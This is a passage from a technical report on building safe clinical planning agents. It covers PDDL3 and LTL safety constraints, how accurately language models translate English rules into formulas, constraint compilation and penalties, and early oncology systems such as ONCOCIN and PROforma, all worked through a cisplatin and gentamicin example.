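The blood-count rule is harder to express. The natural choice, `(sometime-before (dosed) (counted))`, is satisfied by a single count at the start, however many doses follow. The full formula nests temporal operators, which PDDL3 allows only in the few ready-made combinations in the table. PDDL3 constraints also refer only to states, so a modeller who wants to mention an action has to add a fact that records it. For this rule, the "fresh count" precondition is the practical solution.

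The time operators are also limited. `always-within` sets a deadline but no minimum wait, so it cannot make the agent hydrate the patient for at least two hours. `hold-during` keeps a condition true between two fixed times, so it helps with gentamicin only if the infusion's end time is known in advance. In plans without durations, the numbers count steps instead of hours, so "within 24" would mean within 24 steps.

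PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences, which a plan may break for a penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives an example with three preferences, whose penalties are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third scores 11, which is worse than the 6 scored by a plan that breaks the second and third. Preferences suit wishes such as a short hospital stay. A safety constraint has to be hard, or the planner may break it to satisfy enough preferences about convenience.

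### Translation by language models

Few clinicians can write these formulas, so developers increasingly ask language models to translate the English into formulas. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck for safe agents. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct, meaning they described the intended problem.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues published the *Planetarium* benchmark in July 2024. It has 145,918 pairs, each with an English description and a correct PDDL problem file, from three standard toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact ("b1 is on b2") and others summarise ("all the blocks are in one tower"). Many different files can describe the same problem, so to compare two files, Zuo and colleagues convert each into a graph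 of objects and facts, add any facts that the goal implies, and test whether renaming the objects makes the two graphs identical.

Planetarium tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of the open model Gemma 2. Without special training, GPT-4o wrote files that a program could read in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The largest Gemma model reached 34.2%, the upper end of the range, after training on the benchmark's own data. Both scores are from 2024. Many of the errors were rather formal, since the models kept adding object types that the domain did not use. Planetarium tests only initial states and goals, so neither score measures how well models translate safety constraints.

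Newer models have largely solved this task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (September 2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues retested samples of about 60 Planetarium problems and let the models revise their files after automatic feedback. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% when it first saw a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. The small model GPT-4.1-mini got 27% and 42% respectively with the same feedback, so most of the gain came from the stronger models. However, the benchmark had been public for two years, so the models may have seen it in training.

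Informal language is no longer a great obstacle either. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals in plain English for eight settings, four of them standard planning competition problems and four inspired by video games. Colleagues who had never used PDDL wrote over half of the goals. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the facts available, but every model still wrote a formal goal for at least two of those. In a hospital, a language model might likewise write a formal version of a rule about kidney damage when the domain model has no fact for kidney damage.

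Time, numbers and constraints remain harder. On problems with durations or quantities, Rosa and colleagues found that the two strong models matched the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases, although planners could solve nearly all the files. A file that differs from the reference may be equally good, but the faults included missing numbers and missing instructions about what to optimise.

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), Huang, Mohan and colleagues added one sentence to familiar planning problems, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after". The extra sentence roughly halved the share of correct plans across four reasoning models and several formal languages, including PDDL3 and LTL. An earlier robot planner, described in *CaStL* (2024), had the model write a Python script instead of using PDDL's constraints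 field, because direct translation into that field seldom succeeded.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) give the most direct test of translating English into temporal logic, in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 897 distinct random formulas, rewrote many of them in a second form, turned them all into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the result. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered the right meaning for 68% to 69% of the sentences and GPT-5.5 for 63% to 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. When the same kind of formula appeared as an instruction to a robot, Opus was right 48% of the time.

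Random formulas can be stranger than anything a hospital would want, and some have up to 80 symbols, while the blood-count formula has 13. Models may therefore do better on real safety rules. Some of the errors also came from the English paraphrases, 29% of which reviewers had to rewrite. As of late 2026, strong models probably translate simple goals almost perfectly but still get many temporal constraints wrong. This report has no comparable figure for clinical constraints.

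### Well-formed but wrong

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good results on most of its requirements, but for one of them the models often reversed the if-then. This mistake could be dangerous in the cisplatin example. If *adequate* means that the latest count is high enough, then "Give cisplatin only if the count is adequate" is G(dose → adequate). The reversed version, G(adequate → dose), requires a dose whenever the count is adequate and permits one when it is low.

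A planner could then schedule cisplatin for a patient with hardly any white blood cells. The plan checker would find no violation, even if it were a separate program, because it tests the plan against the same faulty formula. The clean result may even do harm if a doctor who would have read the plan closely decides not to.

Automatic tests of the formula catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) applies three tests: a program must be able to read the formula, at least one trace must satisfy it, and at least one must violate it. The reversed cisplatin rule would pass all three. In the paper, 86.2% of one system's formulas passed them, but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

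A correct formula can also fail if its terms don't match those in the data. If it refers to "cisplatin" but the hospital's records use "CDDP", an abbreviation for the same drug, *dose* is never true. Every plan then satisfies the blood-count rule, even one with no blood tests.

### Catching the mistake

Example traces are probably the most useful test, because a nurse or doctor can judge them without knowing any logic. The clinician writes down a few short sequences and decides which ones the rule should allow, preferably before anyone has seen the formula. A program then evaluates the formula on each sequence. The table shows the results for four attempts at the blood-count rule.

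| Trace | Should it pass? | F count | ¬dose W count | Full formula with X | Full formula with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| count, dose, count, dose | Yes | Passes | Passes | Fails (wrong) | Passes |
| count, dose, dose | No | Passes (wrong) | Passes (wrong) | Fails | Fails |
| dose, count | No | Passes (wrong) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| hydrate | Yes | Fails (wrong) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

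Near misses such as *count, dose, dose* are the most informative traces. But the traces reveal only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and none of these four would expose the problem with a low count after a good one. Software can help find more mistakes. Bayat and colleagues used a program called Spot, which converts formulas into automata, to decide whether two formulas have the same meaning. Developers could have two models translate a rule independently and compare the results. If the formulas differ in meaning, some trace satisfies one but not the other, and a clinician can say whether the rule should allow it.

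Back-translation turns the formula back into English for the person who stated the rule. Bayat and colleagues' system does this with fixed templates, and the user must confirm the result before the system builds a controller. A language model adds an explanation, but the user confirms the template version, which follows the formula exactly. A language model's wording might hide a mistake in the formula. The reversed cisplatin rule would come back as something like "always, if the count is adequate, then a dose", and an oncologist would probably object. Longer formulas produce English that is nearly as hard to read as the logic, and Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch.

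Expert review can catch errors that the other methods miss, such as a proposition that does not match the hospital's records. It works best with two people, one who knows the treatment and one who knows the logic. A language model is a doubtful substitute. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether PDDL files matched their descriptions, and it agreed with human reviewers in 13 of 24 cases. It accepted three of the seven files that the reviewers considered wrong. Stronger models may judge better, but they did not test any.

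Lim and colleagues assume that an expert has approved every formula, and admit that this will be hard to keep up in a factory whose products change often. It is easier in hospitals, where a safety rule may stay the same for years and the few hours spent reviewing it are short by comparison.

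## Searching for a plan that keeps the constraints

Once the constraints have an exact form, a planner must find actions that reach the goal without breaking any of them. Classical planning is the simplest setting for this. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines it by three assumptions: the planner knows the whole state, every action has exactly one possible result, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions.

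### How a classical planner works

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. In the usual notation, STRIPS, an action *a* has preconditions, Pre(*a*), facts that it makes true, Add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, Del(*a*). The agent can carry out *a* in state *s* only if *s* contains every precondition. The next state is then

*s*′ = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

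where \ removes facts and ∪ adds them. Without its times, the cisplatin example might have five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | none | fresh-count | none |
| hydrate | none | hydrated | none |
| infuse | fresh-count, hydrated | cisplatin-given, cisplatin-active | fresh-count, hydrated |
| gentamicin | infection | infection-treated, gentamicin-active | none |
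| other-antibiotic | infection | infection-treated | none |

The initial state is {infection} and the goal is {cisplatin-given, infection-treated}.

A forward search starts from the initial state, applies every action whose preconditions are true, and repeats this for each new state until one satisfies the goal. With *n* facts there can be 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion. Planners therefore explore the most promising states first, using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. A common heuristic ignores everything that actions make false, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

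A backward search starts from the goal and works out what must be true before the last action. This step, called regression, has a simple form in STRIPS, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) give in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. If *a* makes none of the facts in φ false, then φ will be true after *a* provided that the following facts are true before it:

R(φ, *a*) = (φ \ Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*)

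Going back through *gentamicin* changes the goal to {cisplatin-given, infection}. Going back through *infuse* gives {infection, fresh-count, hydrated}, and going back through *hydrate* and *test* removes the last two facts. This leaves {infection}, which is the initial state, so the search has found the plan that damages the kidneys, *test, hydrate, infuse, gentamicin*.

### Where to put the constraint

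There are three ways to make the search account for the rule that cisplatin and gentamicin must never act together. The planner can discard every state in which both drugs are active. A compiler, a program that rewrites planning problems, can build the rule into the actions or the goal, for example by giving the action *gentamicin* the extra precondition "cisplatin is not active". Or each violation can add to a plan's penalty score, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score.

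The filter and the compiler both lead to the plan *test, hydrate, infuse, other-antibiotic*. If a violation only adds to a plan's cost, the result depends on the values assigned. When a violation costs 5 and the other antibiotic costs 8 more than gentamicin, the harmful plan still has the lowest total cost.

### Weld and Etzioni's constraints

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) makes safety part of the search for a plan. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. One of the paper's examples is a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Another is a program that meets its goal of bringing disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape.

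Their main constraint, dont-disturb(*C*), compares every later state with the initial one. Let W₀ be the initial state and W*ⱼ* the state after action *j*. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* and every choice θ of objects for the variables in *C*,

if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ then W*ⱼ* ⊨ *C*θ

where ⊨ means "makes true". So whatever was true at the start must stay true, but the agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. If the constraint protects a person's files from being read by others, and one file is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable. For the disk, the constraint is

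dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

which means that anything that starts as a file must either remain one or be on tape.

Any set of these constraints is consistent, because each one only preserves something that was true in the initial state, so a plan that changes nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints can be inconsistent. For example, no plan satisfies both "always P" and "always not P", and no program can decide in general whether a set of constraints in full first-order logic is consistent. Even when the constraints are consistent, there may be no safe plan that reaches the goal.

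Weld and Etzioni's illustration of this point is wrong. They write that dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) requires the agent to leave P unchanged, but by their definition it forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. The constraints dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) together have the intended effect.

Comparing with the initial state is also risky in medicine. If a patient arrives with both drugs already active, the kidney rule is false at the start, so dont-disturb does not enforce it for the rest of the plan, and the agent may give more of either drug. But under PDDL3's `always`, the initial state already violates the rule, so no plan is valid, even one that gives neither drug until both have cleared. Someone has to write a separate rule for such patients.

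### The test and the four responses

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards, adding actions to achieve conditions that the plan still needs. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The comparison has three possible results: no conflict, a certain conflict, or a condition *R* under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint protects P ∨ Q and the action makes P false, then *R* is "Q is false". If the action deletes the file `paper.tex`, *R* is "`paper.tex` is not on tape". Unless there is no conflict, the planner has four possible responses:

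| Response | What the planner does | Deleting `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Not possible, since the file existed at the start |
| Confront | If the effect occurs only under some condition, makes that condition false before the action | Not possible, since deletion has no such condition |
| Evade | Adds steps that make *R* false | Copies the file to tape first |
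| Refuse | Leaves the action out and looks for another way | Frees the space differently, or fails |

For gentamicin after cisplatin, *R* is "cisplatin is active". The planner cannot disavow the effect, because gentamicin was not active at the start, and it cannot confront the effect, because the effect is unconditional. To evade the conflict, it would have to wait until the cisplatin had cleared, but the five actions do not include waiting. It therefore rejects gentamicin and tries the other antibiotic.

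Each test takes time O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of terms in the constraint when written in a standard form. The infusion has four effects and the kidney rule has two terms, so testing one against the other takes about eight comparisons. Some responses take longer, since the planner must search the initial state to disavow an effect and regress *R* through the action to evade it.

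The whole search has no such bound. Ruling out an action leaves fewer possibilities to explore, which can make planning faster. But the shortest safe plan may be much longer than the shortest unsafe one, and if there is no safe plan, the search may never stop.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Sometimes a temporary change is acceptable. Weld and Etzioni's weaker constraint, restore(*C*), depends only on the initial and final states, and the goal overrides the constraint if the two conflict. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user asked for uncompressed files.

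The planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan's effects, adds a cleanup goal for each thing the plan disturbs, and extends the plan to achieve these goals. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests the added actions too. If it cannot achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and goes on to the next.

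The method can fail when two actions would both reach the goal but one causes a change that can't be undone. The first phase may choose that action, and the second phase does not reconsider the choice. Reconsidering it could require searching through every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they tried, and they explain that most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible. Many medical actions are irreversible. An agent could use `restore` to return a pump to its usual settings, but it would need the stronger constraint to avoid damaging a kidney.

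### When the assumptions fail

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct knowledge, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions are indivisible and their effects are certain. Each assumption matters to the safety of the plan, and they leave open how to relax them.

A plan can pass the test and still do harm if the agent's information is wrong. If a backup failed unnoticed, the program deletes the only copy of the file. If the agent has no record that a ward doctor prescribed gentamicin, a plan to give cisplatin also passes. Effects missing from the domain model are just as dangerous, because the planner checks the constraints only against the effects that the model lists. For example, a planner cannot avoid breaking a vase if its model has no fact for a broken vase. Klassen and colleagues note that people usually write planning models by hand for one task,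 and that such models often cannot represent side effects.

Other people's actions can make a safe plan unsafe. For example, the ward doctor may give gentamicin after the agent has finished planning but before the infusion starts. The initial state is also a poor standard for judging a plan when other people are acting. Klassen and colleagues quote a warning by Amodei and colleagues (2016) that an agent penalised for any departure from the initial state will resist changes made by other people and by nature.

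Weld and Etzioni considered making the agent prevent other people's mistakes as well, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. They also feared that such an agent might neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, simulated a robot that had to keep a person out of lava on a grid without knowing where the person was going. The robot tried to stop someone whose route never touched the lava. In a version with two people, it failed to save one of them.

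A dont-disturb constraint handles uncertain effects poorly because it can only be satisfied or violated. If cisplatin sometimes clears slowly, the modeller must either ignore the slow cases or treat them as certain, whereas a limit on probability can account for how common they are. The planner also treats actions as indivisible and checks only the states between them, so it misses harm that begins and ends during an infusion.

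### Compiling constraints away

Dont-disturb needs a planner built to handle it. Later researchers mostly preferred to translate a problem with constraints into an ordinary one that any planner with support for conditional effects can solve. The simplest translation adds the constraint to the preconditions of every action and to the goal.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) compared translation with filtering for constraints that forbid certain states. With 30 minutes for each of 573 solvable problems, filtering solved 271, the simple translation solved 43, and two other translations solved 93 and 152. The translations did badly mainly because planning software first rewrites conditions into a standard form, which can make a complicated constraint exponentially longer. Many of the constraints were long lists of forbidden combinations of roads,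 which grow the most when rewritten this way.

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes TCORE, a compiler that changes only the actions that can affect a constraint. For an `always` constraint, TCORE regresses the condition through each action and, if the result differs from the original condition, adds it as a precondition of that action. Regressing "cisplatin and gentamicin are not both active" through *gentamicin* gives "cisplatin is not active", which becomes a precondition of *gentamicin*. Regressing it through *test* leaves the condition the same, so TCORE does not change *test*.

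To enforce constraints about order, TCORE has to keep track of what has already happened in the plan. For `sometime-before`, it adds a fact that records whether the earlier condition has ever been true, and it blocks any action that would make the later condition true first. For `sometime` and `sometime-after`, which a plan can still satisfy later, it adds a fact that the goal requires to be true at the end.

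On 416 problems, planning with TCORE solved 311. The next best method, an older compiler that turns temporal logic into automata, solved 235, and the best planner with built-in support for PDDL3 solved 228. TCORE did poorly in one of the five settings, a purchasing problem called TPP, where it solved 22 of 98 problems while the older compiler solved 58. TCORE first has to ground the problem, which means writing out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects, and in TPP it often failed to finish this step.

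*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that compile constraints without grounding first. The first, LiftedTCORE, applies regression to the general form of each action. The second, LCC, uses no regression. It lets an action break a constraint and then blocks every later action, so each plan needs an extra final step to check the last state. Mantenoglou and colleagues proved that both compilers preserve exactly the valid plans, apart from LCC's extra step.

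TCORE's output had about 21,000 actions on average and took 5 to 6 seconds to produce, while LCC's had 8 and took 0.003 seconds. But all three solved similar numbers of problems, because the planner they used grounds the problem anyway. Of 280 problems, LCC solved 246, TCORE 245 and LiftedTCORE 238. TCORE was the best of the three on problems with hundreds of constraints.

Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, compile any LTLf formula, including nested ones such as the blood-count rule, into an automaton, a machine that changes state as the plan proceeds. The blood-count rule needs three states: dose forbidden, dose allowed, and rule broken. The automaton starts in "dose forbidden". A blood count moves it to "dose allowed", and a dose then moves it back. A dose given while doses are forbidden moves it to "rule broken".

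The compiler adds effects to the actions that keep the automaton up to date. An action that breaks the rule also deletes a fact called Valid, which the goal requires and no action can restore. The planner can still consider the action, but its heuristic then gives an infinite distance to the goal, so the planner abandons that branch. Zaman and Neary also tried blocking such actions with preconditions. In two robot settings this version timed out with only a few constraints, and in a third it ran out of memory before planning began.

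They also compared seven compilers on 30 standard PDDL3 problems. Theirs, TCORE and two others solved all 30. On the 11 problems that every compiler handled, compiling and planning took an average of 1.88 seconds with their method, 2.16 with TCORE and 1.15 with LCC, although LCC solved only 22 of the 30.

Filtering is probably the better choice for a long list of forbidden states, and compilation for rules about order. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test TCORE, so their results do not show which method is better for simple rules like the one about gentamicin.

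### Side effects as a cost

Filters and compilers enforce only the constraints that somebody has written. A penalty can cover more, because it can apply to every change that the goal does not require. Klassen and colleagues implemented this by adding steps at the end of the plan. After the plan reaches the goal, these steps check each fact that the goal does not specify and add a penalty of 1 if it has changed since the start. The plan with the lowest total penalty is the one with the fewest side effects.

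Klassen and colleagues' main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. It can clean up to three squares. A beaver and a raccoon have three goals between them, and neither can cross oil. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts besides the goal and made all three animal goals unreachable. The plan with the fewest side effects changed 13 but still blocked all three. When the planner penalized blocked goals instead of side effects, the truck cleaned the squares that mattered and blocked only one goal. Finding that plan took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan.

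Simply counting changes treats them all as equally bad, so a planner might accept kidney damage to avoid two trivial changes. Someone has to weight each change by how bad it is, and the planner can then trade one harm against another or against the goal.

### Refusing or paying a penalty

Let *B* be the value of the best plan that breaks a constraint, *S* the value of the best plan that keeps it, and *p* the penalty for breaking it. The planner breaks the constraint whenever the gain from doing so, *B* − *S*, is larger than *p*. Suppose the gentamicin plan is worth 100, the plan with the other antibiotic 70, and the penalty is 40. The planner keeps the constraint, because the gain of 30 is less than the penalty. If the gentamicin plan also frees a chair for another patient, raising its value to 120, the gain becomes 50 and the planner gives gentamicin, although the danger to the kidneys is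 the same.

Even with a higher penalty, the planner will still violate a constraint if the goal is valuable enough. An infinite penalty works like a hard constraint, except that it makes all violating plans equally bad, so the planner cannot choose the least harmful one. Ranking plans first by their violations and then by their value solves that problem. But if there is no safe plan, the planner will still return an unsafe one unless it has the option of doing nothing.

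Weld and Etzioni's practical objection to weighing harms this way was that the planner has to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining them all. With constraints, it can stop at the first acceptable plan. They gave `dont-disturb` priority over the goal, and the goal priority over `restore`. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which plans the order of updates to a system's configuration, similarly uses penalties only for preferences whose violation does not affect safety.

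Some schemes fall between the two. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) describes a counter that rises with each danger, and the goal requires it to end at or below a maximum. If the maximum is zero and no action can lower the counter, this is a hard constraint. A higher maximum allows a few minor dangers. Some actions can also lower the counter, such as cleaning up a spill. Since only the final value matters, a carelessly written planning model could let the agent make up for one danger by removing an unrelated one.

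Penalties suit harm that the treatment cannot fully avoid, such as the strain cisplatin puts on the kidneys. The modeller can set a hard limit on the loss of kidney function and add a penalty for any damage below it. The planner then favours plans that do less damage and rejects any that would cross the limit, however valuable the goal.

Refusal is right when the harm is serious or permanent, the patient can safely wait, and someone else can make the decision. It is harder to defend when waiting is also dangerous. If the patient is allergic to every other suitable antibiotic, the planner cannot both follow the rule against gentamicin and meet the duty to treat the infection. It should then return no plan and report which rules conflict, so that a doctor can decide. If doctors may authorise an exception, the constraint should include it, so that no goal, however important, can replace their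 authorisation.

The agent also needs to detect when no safe plan exists, and running out of time does not prove that. Steinmetz and colleagues tested their methods on 290 problems that had no safe plan. Filtering alone proved 83 of them unsolvable within the time limit. A version that also learned to recognise states from which every route to the goal breaks the constraint proved 139 unsolvable. For the rest, the agent would have to stop at a deadline and call the doctor without knowing whether a safe plan existed.

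## Building a patient's plan from clinical protocols

The search in the cisplatin example covered five actions whose effects were simple enough to list in a table. Planning a whole course of chemotherapy from scratch would require knowing how every drug, dose and interval affects the tumour and the rest of the body, which nobody knows. For many cancers, oncologists do not even know which existing treatment is best, so they enter patients in clinical trials that compare them. Each trial has a protocol, and a planning program for a cancer clinic usually starts from that protocol and fills in what it leaves open.

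AI researchers call a stored outline of this kind a skeletal plan. *A Task-Specific Ontology for Design and Execution of Time-Oriented Skeletal Plans*, by Shahar, Miksch and Johnson, describes clinical guidelines as a shared library of such outlines. A doctor or program works out the details as treatment proceeds. A diabetes guideline may set a target for blood sugar without explaining how to reach it, or recommend a drug without giving the dose. Trial protocols are more detailed, because researchers can compare results only if doctors treat patients the same way. A plan invented by a program would spoil the comparison and would not have been tested in any trial.

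### ONCOCIN

Researchers at Stanford University began work on ONCOCIN, an adviser for cancer clinics, in 1979 and put it into experimental use with lymphoma patients in May 1981. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues wrote in *ONCOCIN* that doctors needed it because a protocol was often 40 to 60 pages long, a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 of them, and busy doctors relied on memory for doses and tests. A longer account, *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, adds that some patients suffered excessive side effects or got too little treatment as a result.

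The doctor examined the patient and entered the findings on a screen laid out like the clinic's paper chart. ONCOCIN then worked through a control block, a fixed list of steps for one task. To calculate a dose, for example, it determined any reduction the patient needed, the units, the maximum dose, the route and the number of days, and then scaled the dose to the patient's body surface area. If-then rules supplied the values. One rule started the next cycle of treatment at 75% of the previous dose if doctors had stopped a cycle early and the patient's blood counts no longer required a reduction.

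ONCOCIN could translate its rules into English to explain its advice, but the English was not always clear. One rule lowered the dose by "the minimum of" two adjustments, one for white cells and one for platelets. Suppose the white cell adjustment reduces the dose to 75% and the platelet adjustment reduces it to 50%. If "adjustment" means the share of the dose to give, the minimum is 50%, and the patient gets half the dose. If it means the amount to take off, the minimum is 25%, and the patient gets 75%. The program probably used the more cautious meaning, but a doctor could not tell that from the sentence.

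Encoding the most complex protocol at Stanford, for a type of lung cancer, took only a month because most of the knowledge was already on paper. But the protocols had gaps. One included an instruction to "consider" another drug if vincristine was too toxic, without explaining how to decide. Shortliffe and colleagues at first left such decisions to the doctor, and they expected encoding the unwritten knowledge behind them to be hard work. The doctor could also change any recommendation, and ONCOCIN recorded the changes for later review.

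### The domino cycle and PROforma

ONCOCIN and its successors at Stanford strongly influenced OaSiS, the program for which Hammond and colleagues carried out their safety review. OaSiS was a shell, meaning it could run any cancer protocol that its notation could express. Fox's group, which built OaSiS, also developed the domino, a general model of how an agent makes decisions. The table follows one cycle of the domino for a patient who develops an infection on the evening of a cisplatin dose.

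| Stage | In the example |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | The patient has an infection, and the cisplatin infusion ended six hours ago |
| Goal | Treat the infection |
| Options | Gentamicin, or another antibiotic |
| Arguments | Both drugs act against the infection; gentamicin also endangers the kidneys |
| Commitment | Use the other antibiotic |
| Plan | A course of doses, with a test to see whether they are working |
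| Action | Order the first dose |

The results of the action become new beliefs, which may lead the agent to revise or abandon its commitment. The cycle also works for diagnosis, where the options are possible diseases and the commitment is a new belief.

The domino agent collects arguments for and against each option and ranks the options by them. Many theories of decision-making would instead have the agent multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, but Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A canonical theory of dynamic decision-making*, object that these numbers are often hard to estimate. Ranking by arguments also suits medicine, because a doctor can read the arguments and dispute them. But, as with a penalty, gentamicin's other advantages might outweigh the danger to the kidneys, so a safety constraint has to remove the drug from the options before the agent compares them.

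PROforma, the language that grew out of this model, builds every clinical process from four types of task:

- An enquiry obtains information, such as a blood count.
- A decision chooses between options by means of arguments, for instance whether to give, reduce or postpone a dose.
- An action does something outside the program, such as ordering an infusion.
- A plan contains other tasks, including smaller plans, and runs them in sequence or in parallel.

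Every task can have a goal, an event that triggers it, and conditions that must be true before and after it. A plan can also have conditions for stopping early. For example, one cycle of cisplatin could be a plan that contains an enquiry for the blood count, a decision about the dose, and actions for hydration and infusion. A sharp fall in kidney function could be a condition for aborting it. In Fox's account, clinicians can write and test such descriptions themselves. The language also has a published formal definition, which helps with verifying protocols mathematically.

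### Five reusable safety rules

A protocol already contains many precautions, but a program that only copies them cannot assess a change that its writers did not foresee. Hammond and colleagues therefore analysed many written protocols to find the general reasons behind the precautions. They left out risks from treatment machines and risks to workers who handle the drugs. The rules they derived fall into five types, shown here with examples that reflect the medical knowledge of 1994.

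| Purpose | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a protective action | If a necessary treatment has a dangerous effect, add an action that helps to avoid it and is compatible with the plan | Folinic acid to limit the damage that methotrexate does to bone marrow |
| Warn about incorrect execution | If doing a necessary action wrongly has a dangerous effect, give a warning | Infuse piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures |
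| Order drugs safely | If one order of two treatments is dangerous, use the other | Taxol before cisplatin |
| Avoid worsening a side effect | Do not take an action that worsens a dangerous effect of a necessary treatment if there is an alternative without that effect | No gentamicin during cisplatin treatment or immediately after it |
| Avoid weakening a treatment | Do not take an action that makes a necessary treatment less effective if the action is unnecessary or has an alternative | No aspirin with one form of interferon; indomethacin does not weaken it |

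Hammond and colleagues wrote four of these as templates with variables for the actions, the effect and the plan, and described the ordering rule only in words. The drug facts go in a separate knowledge base, which is useful because they follow no general pattern. For example, staff must shake a suspension of medroxyprogesterone acetate well before giving it, but must never shake GM-CSF, a drug that stimulates the growth of white blood cells.

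The rules about protective actions and warnings are also useful to protocol writers. A program with a good pharmacological knowledge base could generate the precautions automatically for both the paper protocol and the computer version. Hammond and colleagues thought this would save time but might patronise highly trained clinicians.

The rule about worsening a side effect has five conditions, all of which are true in the cisplatin example:

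| Condition | Cisplatin and gentamicin |
|---|---|
| The treatment is a necessary part of the plan | The protocol requires cisplatin |
| The treatment produces an effect | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys |
| The effect is potentially hazardous | Kidney damage can be severe |
| The other action aggravates the effect or makes it more likely | Gentamicin can also damage the kidneys |
| The other action has an alternative without the effect | Another antibiotic would treat the infection and spare the kidneys |

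The program concludes that nobody should give gentamicin during the cisplatin treatment. The general rule includes only one timing, "during". Hammond and colleagues' example also includes "immediately after", which the template cannot express.

The condition about alternatives has a more serious drawback. If the patient is allergic to every other suitable antibiotic, the condition is false and the rule does not apply. The program then gives no warning about gentamicin, although this is when a doctor most needs one. The same happens if an alternative exists but nobody has entered it in the knowledge base. A safer version would give a warning whenever the other four conditions are true, and use the existence of an alternative only to decide whether to forbid the drug or call a doctor.

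### Vetting a doctor's change

OaSiS computed a suggestion from the protocol, and the doctor could change it. The program stored the agreed decisions in a database and used the two rules about harmful combinations as integrity constraints, which the database must satisfy after every update. Suppose the protocol's plan contains cisplatin and the doctor adds gentamicin. The program tests the proposed entry against the rules, finds that all five conditions are true, and rejects the entry. Since one of the conditions is that an alternative exists, the program can suggest that alternative.

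At first the team wrote the rules as Horn clauses, if-then statements with a list of conditions and a single conclusion. In this form the rules did not capture the order of events, such as whether a protective drug came before or after the danger it was meant to prevent. Nor did they capture obligation, permission and authorisation, which appear often in protocols. The team therefore began to experiment with a modal logic, which adds operators to ordinary statements:

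| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [SAFE]*a* | Doing *a* is safe |
| [AUTH]*a* | Someone with the authority to do so has approved *a* |
| [RECO]*a* | The program may recommend *a* |
| [PREF](*a*, *b*) | *a* is a better choice than *b* |
| [OBLG]*f* | Somebody must do *f*, or make sure that *f* is true |
| [*t*₁, *t*₂]*f* | Someone takes action *f*, or property *f* is true, from *t*₁ to *t*₂ |

The operators separate judgements that a simple yes or no would merge. A consultant may have authorised gentamicin although it is not safe, and another antibiotic may be safe although nobody has authorised it yet. Treating the infection can be obligatory when no particular drug is. In the notation, this patient's situation might be

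[OBLG]infection-treated ∧ ¬[SAFE]gentamicin ∧ [PREF](other-antibiotic, gentamicin)

which tells a program to keep looking for a treatment after it has ruled out gentamicin.

The extra meaning makes some statements harder to compute with. Hammond and colleagues had a procedure for translating statements about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into ordinary first-order logic, which existing programs could process. No such translation exists in general for statements about obligation and preference, so duties, such as the duty to treat an infection, were among the hardest parts to automate.

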